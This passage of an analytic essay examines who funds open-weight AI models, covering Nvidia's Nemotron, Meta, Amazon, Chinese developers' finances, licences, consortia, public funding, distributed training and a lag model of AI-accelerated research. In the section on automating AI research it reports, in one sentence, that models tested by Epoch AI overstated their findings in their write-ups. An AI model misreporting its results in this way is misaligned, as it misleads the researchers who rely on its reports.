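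Lambert describes three ways Nvidia's support could end. Nemotron might become good enough to annoy Nvidia's biggest customers, which sell competing models. Those customers might build their own chips, and Nvidia would lose the profits that pay for Nemotron. Or Nvidia might become so good at building models that it keeps its chips and its best model for itself.

A change of leadership briefly looked like another reason a company might stop releasing open models. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia for 33 years, resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia put its finance chief, Colette Kress, temporarily in charge. Two days later, Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called the resignation "a major setback". He argued that Nvidia's financial interest in open models hadn't changed, but that they had been Huang's personal bet and the money would "very likely dry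 up". He also expected open models to lose a powerful defender in Washington.

Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) reported that the board reinstated Huang on November 23. By early December, Nvidia had announced its next model, Nemotron 4 Super, for the first quarter of 2027. Eleven days was too short a time to show whether Nvidia would have cut the funding. But if Lambert was right about Huang's role, America's largest budget for open models depends partly on one person's enthusiasm.

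Amazon has a similar commercial motive, since it rents out computing power and makes its own chips. Its Ergo model, published on December 1, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Customers can download the weights or use the model through Amazon's cloud, where it runs on Amazon's Trainium3 chips and costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Lambert says Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China. Amazon plans to train larger models, but it would have less reason to publish them if customers mostly ran them elsewhere, or if it could earn more by offering them only in its own cloud.

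A company with the money and motive to support open development may still not reach the frontier. Dylan Patel, the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, argues in a podcast Lambert quotes that the real shortage is of talent, because most of the best people already work at the leading closed labs. He points out that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have regularly fallen behind the best Chinese labs despite spending more.

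### Weakening rivals

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to let the price of AI models fall. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, and a strong free alternative limits what they can charge. Lambert predicted that publishing Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 would "severely hamper" the two companies' revenue growth. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gives a different reason for openness, saying that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI.

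Meta has changed course twice. It published the Llama models for years, then kept the first Muse Spark models closed. In August 2026 it released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and on October 15 it released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

The blog post *Open Weight Durability* attributes these changes to Meta's position in the race, arguing that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. The blogger suspects that Chinese developers would also stop if they overtook Claude and GPT. This rule fits Meta's history only loosely. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed models when Meta released it in July 2024, and Meta was hardly ahead when it turned to closed models after Llama 4 disappointed people.

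The licence for Muse Spark Open is also hard to square with a plan to undercut rivals. Any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. If Meta only wanted to push down the price of AI, it would let every cloud company host the model as cheaply as possible. It seems to want some of the revenue too, or at least to keep it from competing cloud companies. If selling access became a large business for Meta, falling prices would hurt it, and it would no longer have this motive for publishing.

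### Winning users from behind

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek began with few customers and little reputation outside China. Many foreign companies would not send their data to a Chinese server, but they can download a Chinese model and run it themselves, or rent it from a host they trust. Publishing the weights therefore lets these developers reach users they otherwise could not. Lambert thinks being seen to keep up with the frontier is also crucial to their fundraising.

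Chinese models have won users and now account for 46.4 percent of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, compared with 35.7 percent for American models, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). But Anthropic receives more than half of all spending there with only 14.8 percent of the tokens, partly because its models cost more. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that a typical task costs $0.04 to $0.50 with Chinese models and $2 to $4 with Claude, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026).

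The change is smaller outside such marketplaces. Fortune (2026) reported that Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for services that host open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July.

So far, investors have rewarded these releases more than customers have. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, when its annualised revenue was about $1 billion. Such a company can keep publishing its models as long as the attention brings in capital. Once it is well known, further attention helps it less and publishing loses it more sales.

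Alibaba may already have reached that point. It kept Qwen3-Max closed, and Alderson noted in 2026 that it increasingly offered new models first, and sometimes only, through its own service. Unlike a start-up, Alibaba has a cloud business that can earn money from a closed model. Moonshot, by contrast, published both Kimi K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, even though K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the closed frontier. Being close to the leaders hasn't yet made Moonshot stop, but *Open Weight Durability* describes the case where a Chinese developer overtakes them, which none has done.

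### Selling customisation

Reflection AI plans to publish its models and earn money by helping organisations use them. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising an interview with Reflection AI's chief executive, Misha Laskin, compared the plan to that of Red Hat, which sells support for free software. Laskin expected customers to be either organisations for which closed models work well but cost too much, or those with unusual private data that closed models were not trained on. Both groups need a model they can alter, and most of these customers need help doing so.

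Since its October 2025 announcement, Reflection has released one model, Beam. It published the weights along with the recipes for the later stages of training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use them commercially. Beam trails the best open models, but Reflection says it matches GLM-5.2 on difficult reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the computing. Help Net Security advised treating that as a rough guide, because Reflection's formula leaves out several of the costs of running a model. Reflection has begun training a successor, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026).

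Reflection's revenue is far below its costs. The company has agreements with 17 American national laboratories and the Pentagon, and plans a large data centre in South Korea with the retailer Shinsegae, but FutureSearch describes all of these as memoranda without a price. FutureSearch's central forecast is that Reflection will have annualised revenue of $60 million at the end of 2027, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. Reflection's rented chips cost about $1.8 billion a year, 30 times the central forecast.

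Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion in total, enough for roughly two and a half years of chips at that rate if it bought nothing else. Mynavi News puts its computing contracts at more than $7 billion through 2029, though FutureSearch notes that either side can end the largest one with 90 days' notice. So for the next few years, investors will decide whether Reflection keeps publishing. Nvidia, already an investor, was in talks in October to invest more or buy the company, according to a Financial Times report cited by FutureSearch. Either deal would tie Reflection's future to Nvidia's own reasons for supporting open models.

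Z.ai's experience suggests that customisation can be profitable but hard to expand. In 2025 it earned 73.7 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, mostly for governments, state companies and banks, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research) of about 49 percent. By the first half of 2026, these installations had dropped to 13.5 percent of revenue. Z.ai had chosen to cut back because each one needed its own delivery and maintenance, so costs grew along with sales. Reflection could run into the same problem. It would also compete with firms that customise other companies' open models, possibly including Beam, without paying to train one.

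### Licences that charge the largest users

Several developers now publish their weights but try to charge the biggest companies that use them. Brand says that developers switched to permissive licences after DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and are now switching back.

| Model | Weights published | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
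| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Companies that sell access to models and earn over $20 million a year need a separate agreement |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | Companies earning over $20 million a year need a separate agreement before selling access |
| Beam (Reflection) | October 2026 | Apache 2.0, with no revenue limit |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | Revenue sharing and an acceptable-use policy |

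The trend isn't universal. DeepSeek uses a permissive licence, and Lambert says that Nvidia and Thinking Machines do too. Park (2026), in *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses*, found that some Chinese developers released small, fast models under permissive licences to attract users, but set revenue limits in the licences for their large models. This is close to the split Lambert forecast, except that the large models can still be downloaded.

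Moonshot's terms could bring in a lot of money. 张 cites a Reuters report that the company is seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting Kimi K3. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) reported that outside companies handled about 75 percent of the use of another open model, Z.ai's GLM-5, on OpenRouter in one 24-hour period in September. If hosts had the same share of Kimi K3's use and everyone charged the same price, Moonshot would collect 25 cents of each dollar customers spent on the model without the agreements. With them, at the full 30 percent, it would collect 47.5 cents (25 + 0.3 × 75), and it would have no serving costs on the extra money.

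Moonshot may never collect that much. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, so Moonshot might be unable to enforce the licence against a host that refused to pay. The limit also doesn't apply to companies that run the model only for themselves. Lambert considers it a crucial question whether revenue sharing is working, and nobody outside the companies seems to know yet.

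Brand doubts that Ergo's licence fees will matter to a company as rich as Amazon, and thinks they create needless legal work for customers. The terms may be meant mainly to stop rival clouds from offering the model cheaply. Such fees could determine whether a start-up like Moonshot can afford to keep publishing its models. Alderson sees stricter licences as a sign that open-weight models are becoming less open, which is true for cloud companies. But a developer that can charge the largest hosts has less reason to withhold its next model from everyone else.

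### Chinese developers' money

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, written for Interconnects, Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble raising money, "as soon as later this year", and expected the effects to show in their models three to nine months later.

At the start of 2026 that looked likely. When Z.ai and MiniMax went public that January, they were losing more than $10 for every dollar they earned, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.)

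But investors then gave Chinese developers far more money than before. A group of leading companies that includes Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan privately in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, the group raised 179 billion yuan, or roughly $27 billion, from private investors and share listings. Both totals are Rhodium's, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). According to Forkast, Moonshot raised $1 billion in May at a valuation of $18 billion, and its next round two months later valued it at $35 billion.

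The state supplied some of this money. About a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026 came from state funds and related institutions, and a national AI fund was the main investor in Moonshot's summer round. Caixin Global (2026) reported that another state fund, created to develop the chip industry, had been invited to invest in DeepSeek.

Even $27 billion is small compared with the leading companies' budgets. It would have paid for about eight months of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate of spending.

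Revenue has also grown quickly, though from very little. Z.ai's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. In October, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines Epoch's revenue estimates, as reported by 张, with Rhodium's estimates of valuations and margins.

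| Company | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 | – |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – | – |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 | – |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 163 | 45% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | – | 18% |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI income. Rhodium puts DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million. Epoch's figure would put DeepSeek's valuation at about 80 times its revenue, which is still very high.

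Publishing weights is one reason for the low margins, since outside hosts force down prices. DeepSeek is an exception. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek keeps 70 to 80 percent of what it charges for access to its V4 models after direct costs, because it runs them very efficiently. It also uses more than 70 percent of its chips to train models rather than serve customers. So an open developer can earn a good margin on its own sales, even when most customers buy elsewhere.

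None of the four start-ups could keep pace on revenue alone. At a margin of 26 percent, Z.ai's revenue would leave about $470 million a year for research and everything else. That is twice what it spent on research compute in the year to June 2025, but the cost of staying near the frontier has risen several-fold since. If investors stopped adding money and every developer's research budget became proportional to its revenue, Z.ai would spend about 1/36 as much on research as Anthropic. Under the simple lag model used earlier, it would be about 16 months behind, or 10 months if imitation let it achieve four times as much per dollar.

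Lambert was therefore wrong about the timing, at least through August. His reason for worrying still holds, because these companies depend on investors who are paying for future growth. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, told CNBC that the companies will rely heavily on a favourable stock market, which has historically been hard to bet on in China. Moonshot has reportedly filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek is also preparing to list, so both may soon need public investors who will pay for that growth too.

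The larger Chinese companies have less money to spare than they did in 2025. The combined free cash flow (cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If funding ran out this winter, the first effects on Chinese models would appear between about March and September 2027, based on Lambert's delay of three to nine months.

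## Shared and public funding for open frontier models

If the companies that publish large open models run out of money or decide to stop, the organisations that use those models could jointly fund new ones. Governments and charities could also contribute money, and volunteers could lend their computers. Premise 4 of the closing-window claim is that none of these groups will do so.

### The consortium proposal

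Lambert argued in an essay for Interconnects that companies will eventually fund a shared set of open models, and that this is the only way to pay for near-frontier open models in the long run. He formed this view after talking to Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads Marin, a project that builds fully open models. He thinks many companies that can't afford their own model would still pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough of them joined. In return, members would influence decisions such as model sizes, or get each model early so they had time to build tools for it.

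A consortium that spent $5 billion a year on research compute would be spending about half of what a frontier company seems to spend in 2026. Each member would pay $500 million if ten members split the cost equally, or $100 million if fifty did. The table shows each member's share after two years if the budget grows as fast as OpenAI's research compute (about 2.2-fold a year) or as fast as the cost of final training runs (3.5-fold a year).

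| | Now | After two years at 2.2-fold growth | After two years at 3.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $5 billion | $24 billion | $61 billion |
| One of ten members | $500 million | $2.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
| One of fifty members | $100 million | $480 million | $1.2 billion |

Many large companies could pay $100 million a year, but few would pay $1.2 billion for a model they didn't control. At the faster rate, keeping each share at $100 million would take more than 600 members. If the fifty members kept their payments flat instead, the consortium would fall behind. In the simple lag model, without gains from imitation, a developer with half the leader's budget is 3 months behind, and would be 14 months behind after two years of flat spending.

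Publishing the weights also weakens the reason to join. Suppose an open model is worth $300 million a year to a bank. The bank should pay its $100 million if the project would collapse without it. But if the other 49 members will go ahead anyway, the bank can free ride by staying out and downloading the weights. It loses only the early access and the influence, so joining makes sense only if those two benefits are worth $100 million. The consortium could make early access more valuable by delaying the public release, but then everyone else would get an older model.

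Lambert's own instinct is to say that a consortium will fail, because training a model takes intense focus on one vision and a consortium has to serve every member. A phone maker may want a model small enough for a handset while a software company wants the strongest possible coding agent, and the two projects would compete for compute. A commenter on the essay added that members would withhold their best training methods and compete by building private improvements on top of the shared model. Lambert still calls a consortium inevitable because he expects economic pressure to outweigh these problems.

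Shared funding would probably be slow to set up. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation with the policy writer Dean Ball, Lambert guessed that it would take a couple of years. The shares in the table would be growing in the meantime. He also imagined companies the size of Netflix giving "millions of dollars" each, far less than $100 million.

Rival companies sometimes pool resources. In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium supporting the Genesis Mission, an American government programme for using AI in science (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). But these contributions are not for open models, and they probably cost the companies less than their list price and may win them customers.

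### Nvidia's coalition

The closest existing project to Lambert's consortium is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia (2026) announced in March. Its eight founding members were Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia and Mistral were to build a base model on Nvidia's cloud service, and the Nemotron 4 family would be based on that model. The members would contribute data, tests and expertise. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, offered performance requirements and test data. Nvidia mentions no payments by members, so it seems to be paying nearly all the cost.

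According to Nvidia, eight more companies were joining by December, including Databricks and Cognition, and existing members had supplied datasets, practice environments and records of agents at work. The first Nemotron 4 model has not been released, so the coalition apparently has not finished a model in its first nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* suggests that the partners matter less as co-authors than as companies that benefit if open models succeed. Two founding members, Reflection and Thinking Machines, have meanwhile released large open models that compete with Nemotron.

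Nvidia's $26 billion for open models covers five years, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. That averages $5.2 billion a year, about as much as the fifty-member consortium would raise. Less may be available for computing. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Nemotron 3.5 Just Launched* cites a report that Nvidia has capped cloud computing for Nemotron at $7 billion through its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. That would be $3.5 billion a year over two fiscal years. Nvidia therefore has perhaps a third to a half of a frontier company's research compute budget, and the lag model would put it 3 to 5 months behind.

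Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In July, Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, scored 41 and still trailed the best Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. Nvidia has yet to spend most of its money for open models, and the largest Nemotron 4 should have more than a trillion parameters, about twice as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. But Nvidia's results so far suggest that a consortium could raise $5 billion a year and still not produce a frontier model.

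### Fully open models built on grants and gifts

Marin began at Stanford in 2024 with chips on loan from Google. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the project had only one full-time employee until it joined the non-profit Open Athena about a year earlier, and it now has ten. In August 2026, the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them for each token. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

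Dial (2026) reported in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the first stage of the model's training ended on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens. It ran on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about 80 days, or roughly 1.5 million chip-hours. Reflection used nearly five times as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning alone when it trained Beam. Marin had one chance to get the run right before a December deadline, so Dial preferred designs that had already worked in two smaller runs, giving up some possible gains to lower the risk of failure. The team published its forecast of the result in advance and let anyone watch the training live.

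*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Marin's previous model, Snowball, is 9 to 15 months behind open-weight models of similar size. This is one of the few estimates of how far fully open models trail. Snowball must be further behind the frontier, because the best open-weight models are much larger and still trail closed models. Other start-ups buy material for reinforcement learning from brokers, but Marin chose not to.

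Ai2, which makes the Olmo models, is older and better funded. Lambert, who worked there at the time, told Ball that it has budgets on the order of $100 million. Ai2 says that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it a five-year, $152 million grant in 2025 to build open models for science, and that new Nvidia chips are now running under the grant. The grant averages about $30 million a year.

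In 2026 Ai2 lost its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Olmo's leader, Hanna Hajishirzi, to Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* links the departures to a change at Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers applied AI to expensive model development and now wants a proposal for each project. Ai2's chairman, Bill Hilf, said that a non-profit can hardly compete on charitable money when companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model, as 陳 reported in *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*. Even the foundation's entire endowment would last less than four months at a frontier company's rate of spending on research compute. Ai2 has nonetheless continued its work, and on November 30 it began a week of fully open releases.

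Switzerland used public money to fund Apertus, a 2025 model with up to 70 billion parameters. According to Mozilla, a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Lambert thinks the Swiss are doing a good job but suffer from staff turnover and the usual problems of working as a consortium.

The table compares the three projects with Grok 4, which took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. The compute estimates are based on each model's size and the approximate amount of text it trained on, assuming six operations per weight per token.

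| Model | Main support | Approximate training compute | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Foundation, US government and Nvidia | 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP | 430 times as much |
| Marin 535B | Huang Foundation and Open Athena | 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP | 200 times as much |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public funds | 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP | 80 times as much |

Nvidia or its chief executive supports the coalition, Marin and Ai2. Outside Nvidia and the start-ups it has backed, the American open-weight sector remains small, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. If Nvidia withdrew its support, it could hurt all three projects at once, even though they look like separate alternatives to company funding.

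### Public and multinational proposals

The most detailed public plan is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) address what they call bridge powers, countries outside the United States and China that have AI talent and money but not enough to build frontier models alone. They propose that these countries pool their computing, researchers and data, as European countries did for physics at CERN and for aircraft at Airbus.

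In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had known clusters with computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1.08 million in the United States. If all 79,000 had run together continuously, they could have completed Grok 4's final training run, which took 246 million chip-hours, in about 130 days. But final runs take about a tenth of research compute, so the whole development effort would have taken roughly three and a half years.

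The blueprint counts over €20 billion in EU commitments, including five "gigafactories" due to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. It also projects that the leading company's cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, so the EU's money would pay for about one such cluster. It projects that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, assuming costs grow 2.4-fold a year. If they grew 3.5-fold a year, that run would cost about $21 billion.

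Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up would take much more investment. They hope to save money by betting on new methods instead of matching American spending, and they want appointed managers to run the project so that member states don't have to agree on every decision. Like Reflection a month earlier, they warn that the time to act is running out.

The plan might do nothing for open development even if it succeeded. A note at the end lets the founding members choose whether to license the models, host them centrally or release them openly, and assumes licensing only as an illustration. Guaranteed access is one of the main benefits the blueprint offers members, and open release would extend it to countries that hadn't paid. Lambert suspects that governments will choose openness anyway, because a closed model worse than the American ones would give them little power.

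Ball sees another reason for governments to fund open models. Many foreign officials fear that an American president could cut off the closed models their public services rely on, and open weights would protect them against that. He suggests that sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, which hold trillions of dollars, could contribute. But he thinks a global consortium would probably be bad for the world. He is pessimistic about open models for the next five years, though not in the long run.

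American proposals are less specific about money. In *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), the Open Source Initiative and a group led by Carnegie Mellon University called for more investment in open models but did not name a sum. Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, had earlier urged companies to fund long-term academic work through public-private partnerships, but it did not propose a budget either.

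In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes a plan that would need hardly any public money. The leading labs want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the plan, any lab using the exemption would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they pass independent risk tests. These models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to their owners' businesses. The institute concedes that this range is narrow, and the range presumably lies below the frontier.

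### Training spread over many sites

Some developers hope to train models without a single huge cluster by linking smaller clusters, or volunteers' machines, over the internet. The difficulty is moving data between them. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different pieces of text, and each group calculates its own adjustments to the weights. The groups must then average their adjustments before starting the next step, or their copies of the model will diverge.

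Marin's large run shows how much data machines exchange when they train a model together. Dial gives 46.1 million tokens per step, so training on 18 trillion tokens took about 390,000 steps, or one every 18 seconds. At two bytes per weight, a full set of adjustments for 535 billion weights is a little over a terabyte. Sending it once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is fast for a home, would take 2.4 hours, and sending it 390,000 times would take more than a century. Links inside a data centre are hundreds of times faster.

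The usual remedy is to synchronise less often. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Averaging once every 500 steps would cut the century of synchronising to about 11 weeks, roughly as long as Marin's run took. Sites can cut the time further by rounding the numbers they send or by sending only the largest changes.

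The copies of the model diverge between averages, which wastes some of the work, usually more as more sites take part. In the simplest versions, each site must also hold the whole model, so home computers can't train large ones. The volunteers therefore tend to be people or companies with servers full of data-centre chips.

The largest run of this kind by early 2026 was probably Covenant-72B, in which participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 5×10²³ FLOP, a fifth of Marin's total and a thousandth of Grok 4's.

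Spreading a training run across many sites doesn't reduce the computation it needs, so someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity. This approach may be more useful to governments than to volunteers, because governments already own supercomputers that they can't move to one place. Abecassis and colleagues propose linking data centres across borders for this reason, although they expect concentrated clusters to keep some advantage.

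### What staying near the frontier would cost

None of these efforts has reached the frontier, and only Nvidia's has a budget within a factor of three of a frontier company's. Staying behind the frontier is much cheaper. In the lag model, a developer with no help from imitation can stay six months behind on about a quarter of the leader's budget, or $2.5 billion a year if the leader spends $10 billion. Staying a year behind takes about a sixteenth, or $635 million.

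Fifty companies could raise $635 million by giving less than $13 million each, close to what Lambert imagined. But if frontier costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, each company's share would reach about $155 million after two years. A laboratory with a $100 million budget would already be 20 months behind. These figures are optimistic for a small non-profit, which may struggle to hire enough good researchers.

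Premise 4 therefore looks mostly right for frontier models, since no group of buyers or governments has yet committed enough money. It looks wrong for fully open models a year or two behind the frontier, which a few donors and public bodies can keep funding.

The value of such models depends on who uses them. Dial argues that a model meant to be customers' first choice is worth little unless it is among the best, while a research model loses value only gradually as it falls behind. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models are among the heaviest users of Olmo, according to Lambert, and they need its training data more than the highest score.

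## Whether open development could recover after falling behind

Falling behind does not necessarily prevent a developer from catching up later. The window that Reflection AI described is the last one only if premise 5 is true and developers that fall behind cannot catch up.

In the simple lag model, a developer's lag depends only on its current budget relative to the leader's. A developer that trained nothing for three years and then got half the leader's budget would end up about 3 months behind, once it had hired a team and set up a cluster. Lock-in requires an advantage that grows by itself, faster than rivals can copy it or raise the money to offset it, because an advantage that stays the same size only adds a fixed number of months to the lag.

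Companies have started late or fallen behind and still reached the frontier. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 it had carried out the largest known training run. Google trailed OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding in May 2026, but in October its Gemini 4 Carbon topped a leading index. Both companies had billions to spend. Catching up gets more expensive every year, which could shut out open developers without that kind of money, though a single rich backer could still fund their return.

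### Revenue, users and compute

In one proposed feedback loop, a better model attracts customers, their payments buy compute, and the compute produces a better model. Anthropic fits this pattern well. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic now spends more on compute in a week than it did in all of 2023. In the spring it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. xAI, which was behind Anthropic, had been using Colossus 1 itself.

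But this loop was not enough for OpenAI to lock out Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had the higher revenue. Investors had funded its growth before customers did. An open developer would find this harder to repeat, because other companies can host its models and take much of the revenue.

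There are also plenty of chips that the leaders don't use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would have needed about 1 percent of the world's total.

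The leaders' share of the world's compute is rising, but it can't rise forever, and Epoch AI finds that growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. Once the leaders' compute grew only as fast as the world's, a follower that kept 1 or 2 percent of the world's chips would stop falling further behind.

The leaders' other advantage is the data they get from their users. Open developers get less of it because requests go to whichever company hosts the model. But such data probably loses value quickly as models become able to do the tasks in it. If so, a newcomer would need many current users but wouldn't have to match all the data the leader had collected over the years.

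### Models that speed up research

If the best models speed up AI research, their owners can build the next ones sooner and extend their lead. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

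In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Part of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks. The agents' success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute.

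So far, the effect on the models looks smaller. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17 percent higher, but the periods and the versions of the index differ, and developers were also adding compute.

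People still supply most of the central ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers said people came up with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

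Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the models' inventions with a human-devised method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That method came from a recent paper the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 percent of the human method's gain after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated their findings in their write-ups. The test covered only one method, and the models might do better or worse on another.

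Agents also did badly on broader research questions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. They knew AI had written them, which may have affected their judgment, but the agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

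On narrower problems, the best closed models have a clear lead. The start-up Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. None found a fundamentally new method, but Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, which included the open model Kimi K3.

A small pilot study gives some idea of how much a newer model helps. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which is about four months older, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

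The lag model can show roughly when this loop would lock followers out. Suppose that each four months of lead in the models used for research makes a research budget go s times as far. Suppose also that a follower has only its own models to work with, so that its tools are as far behind as its products. A longer lag then means worse tools, which lengthen the lag again. Solving for the lag in years gives:

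L = ln(1/(rd)) ÷ (ln(gh) − 3 ln s)

As before, r is the follower's budget as a fraction of the leader's, d is the gain from imitation, g is the yearly growth in frontier costs, and h is the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability. The 3 is the number of four-month periods in a year. The table uses the earlier values of g and h and assumes the follower has a tenth of the leader's budget and gains nothing from imitation.

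| Gain from models four months newer (s) | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 12 or 13 months |
| 1.5 | 18 months |
| 1.8 | 28 months |
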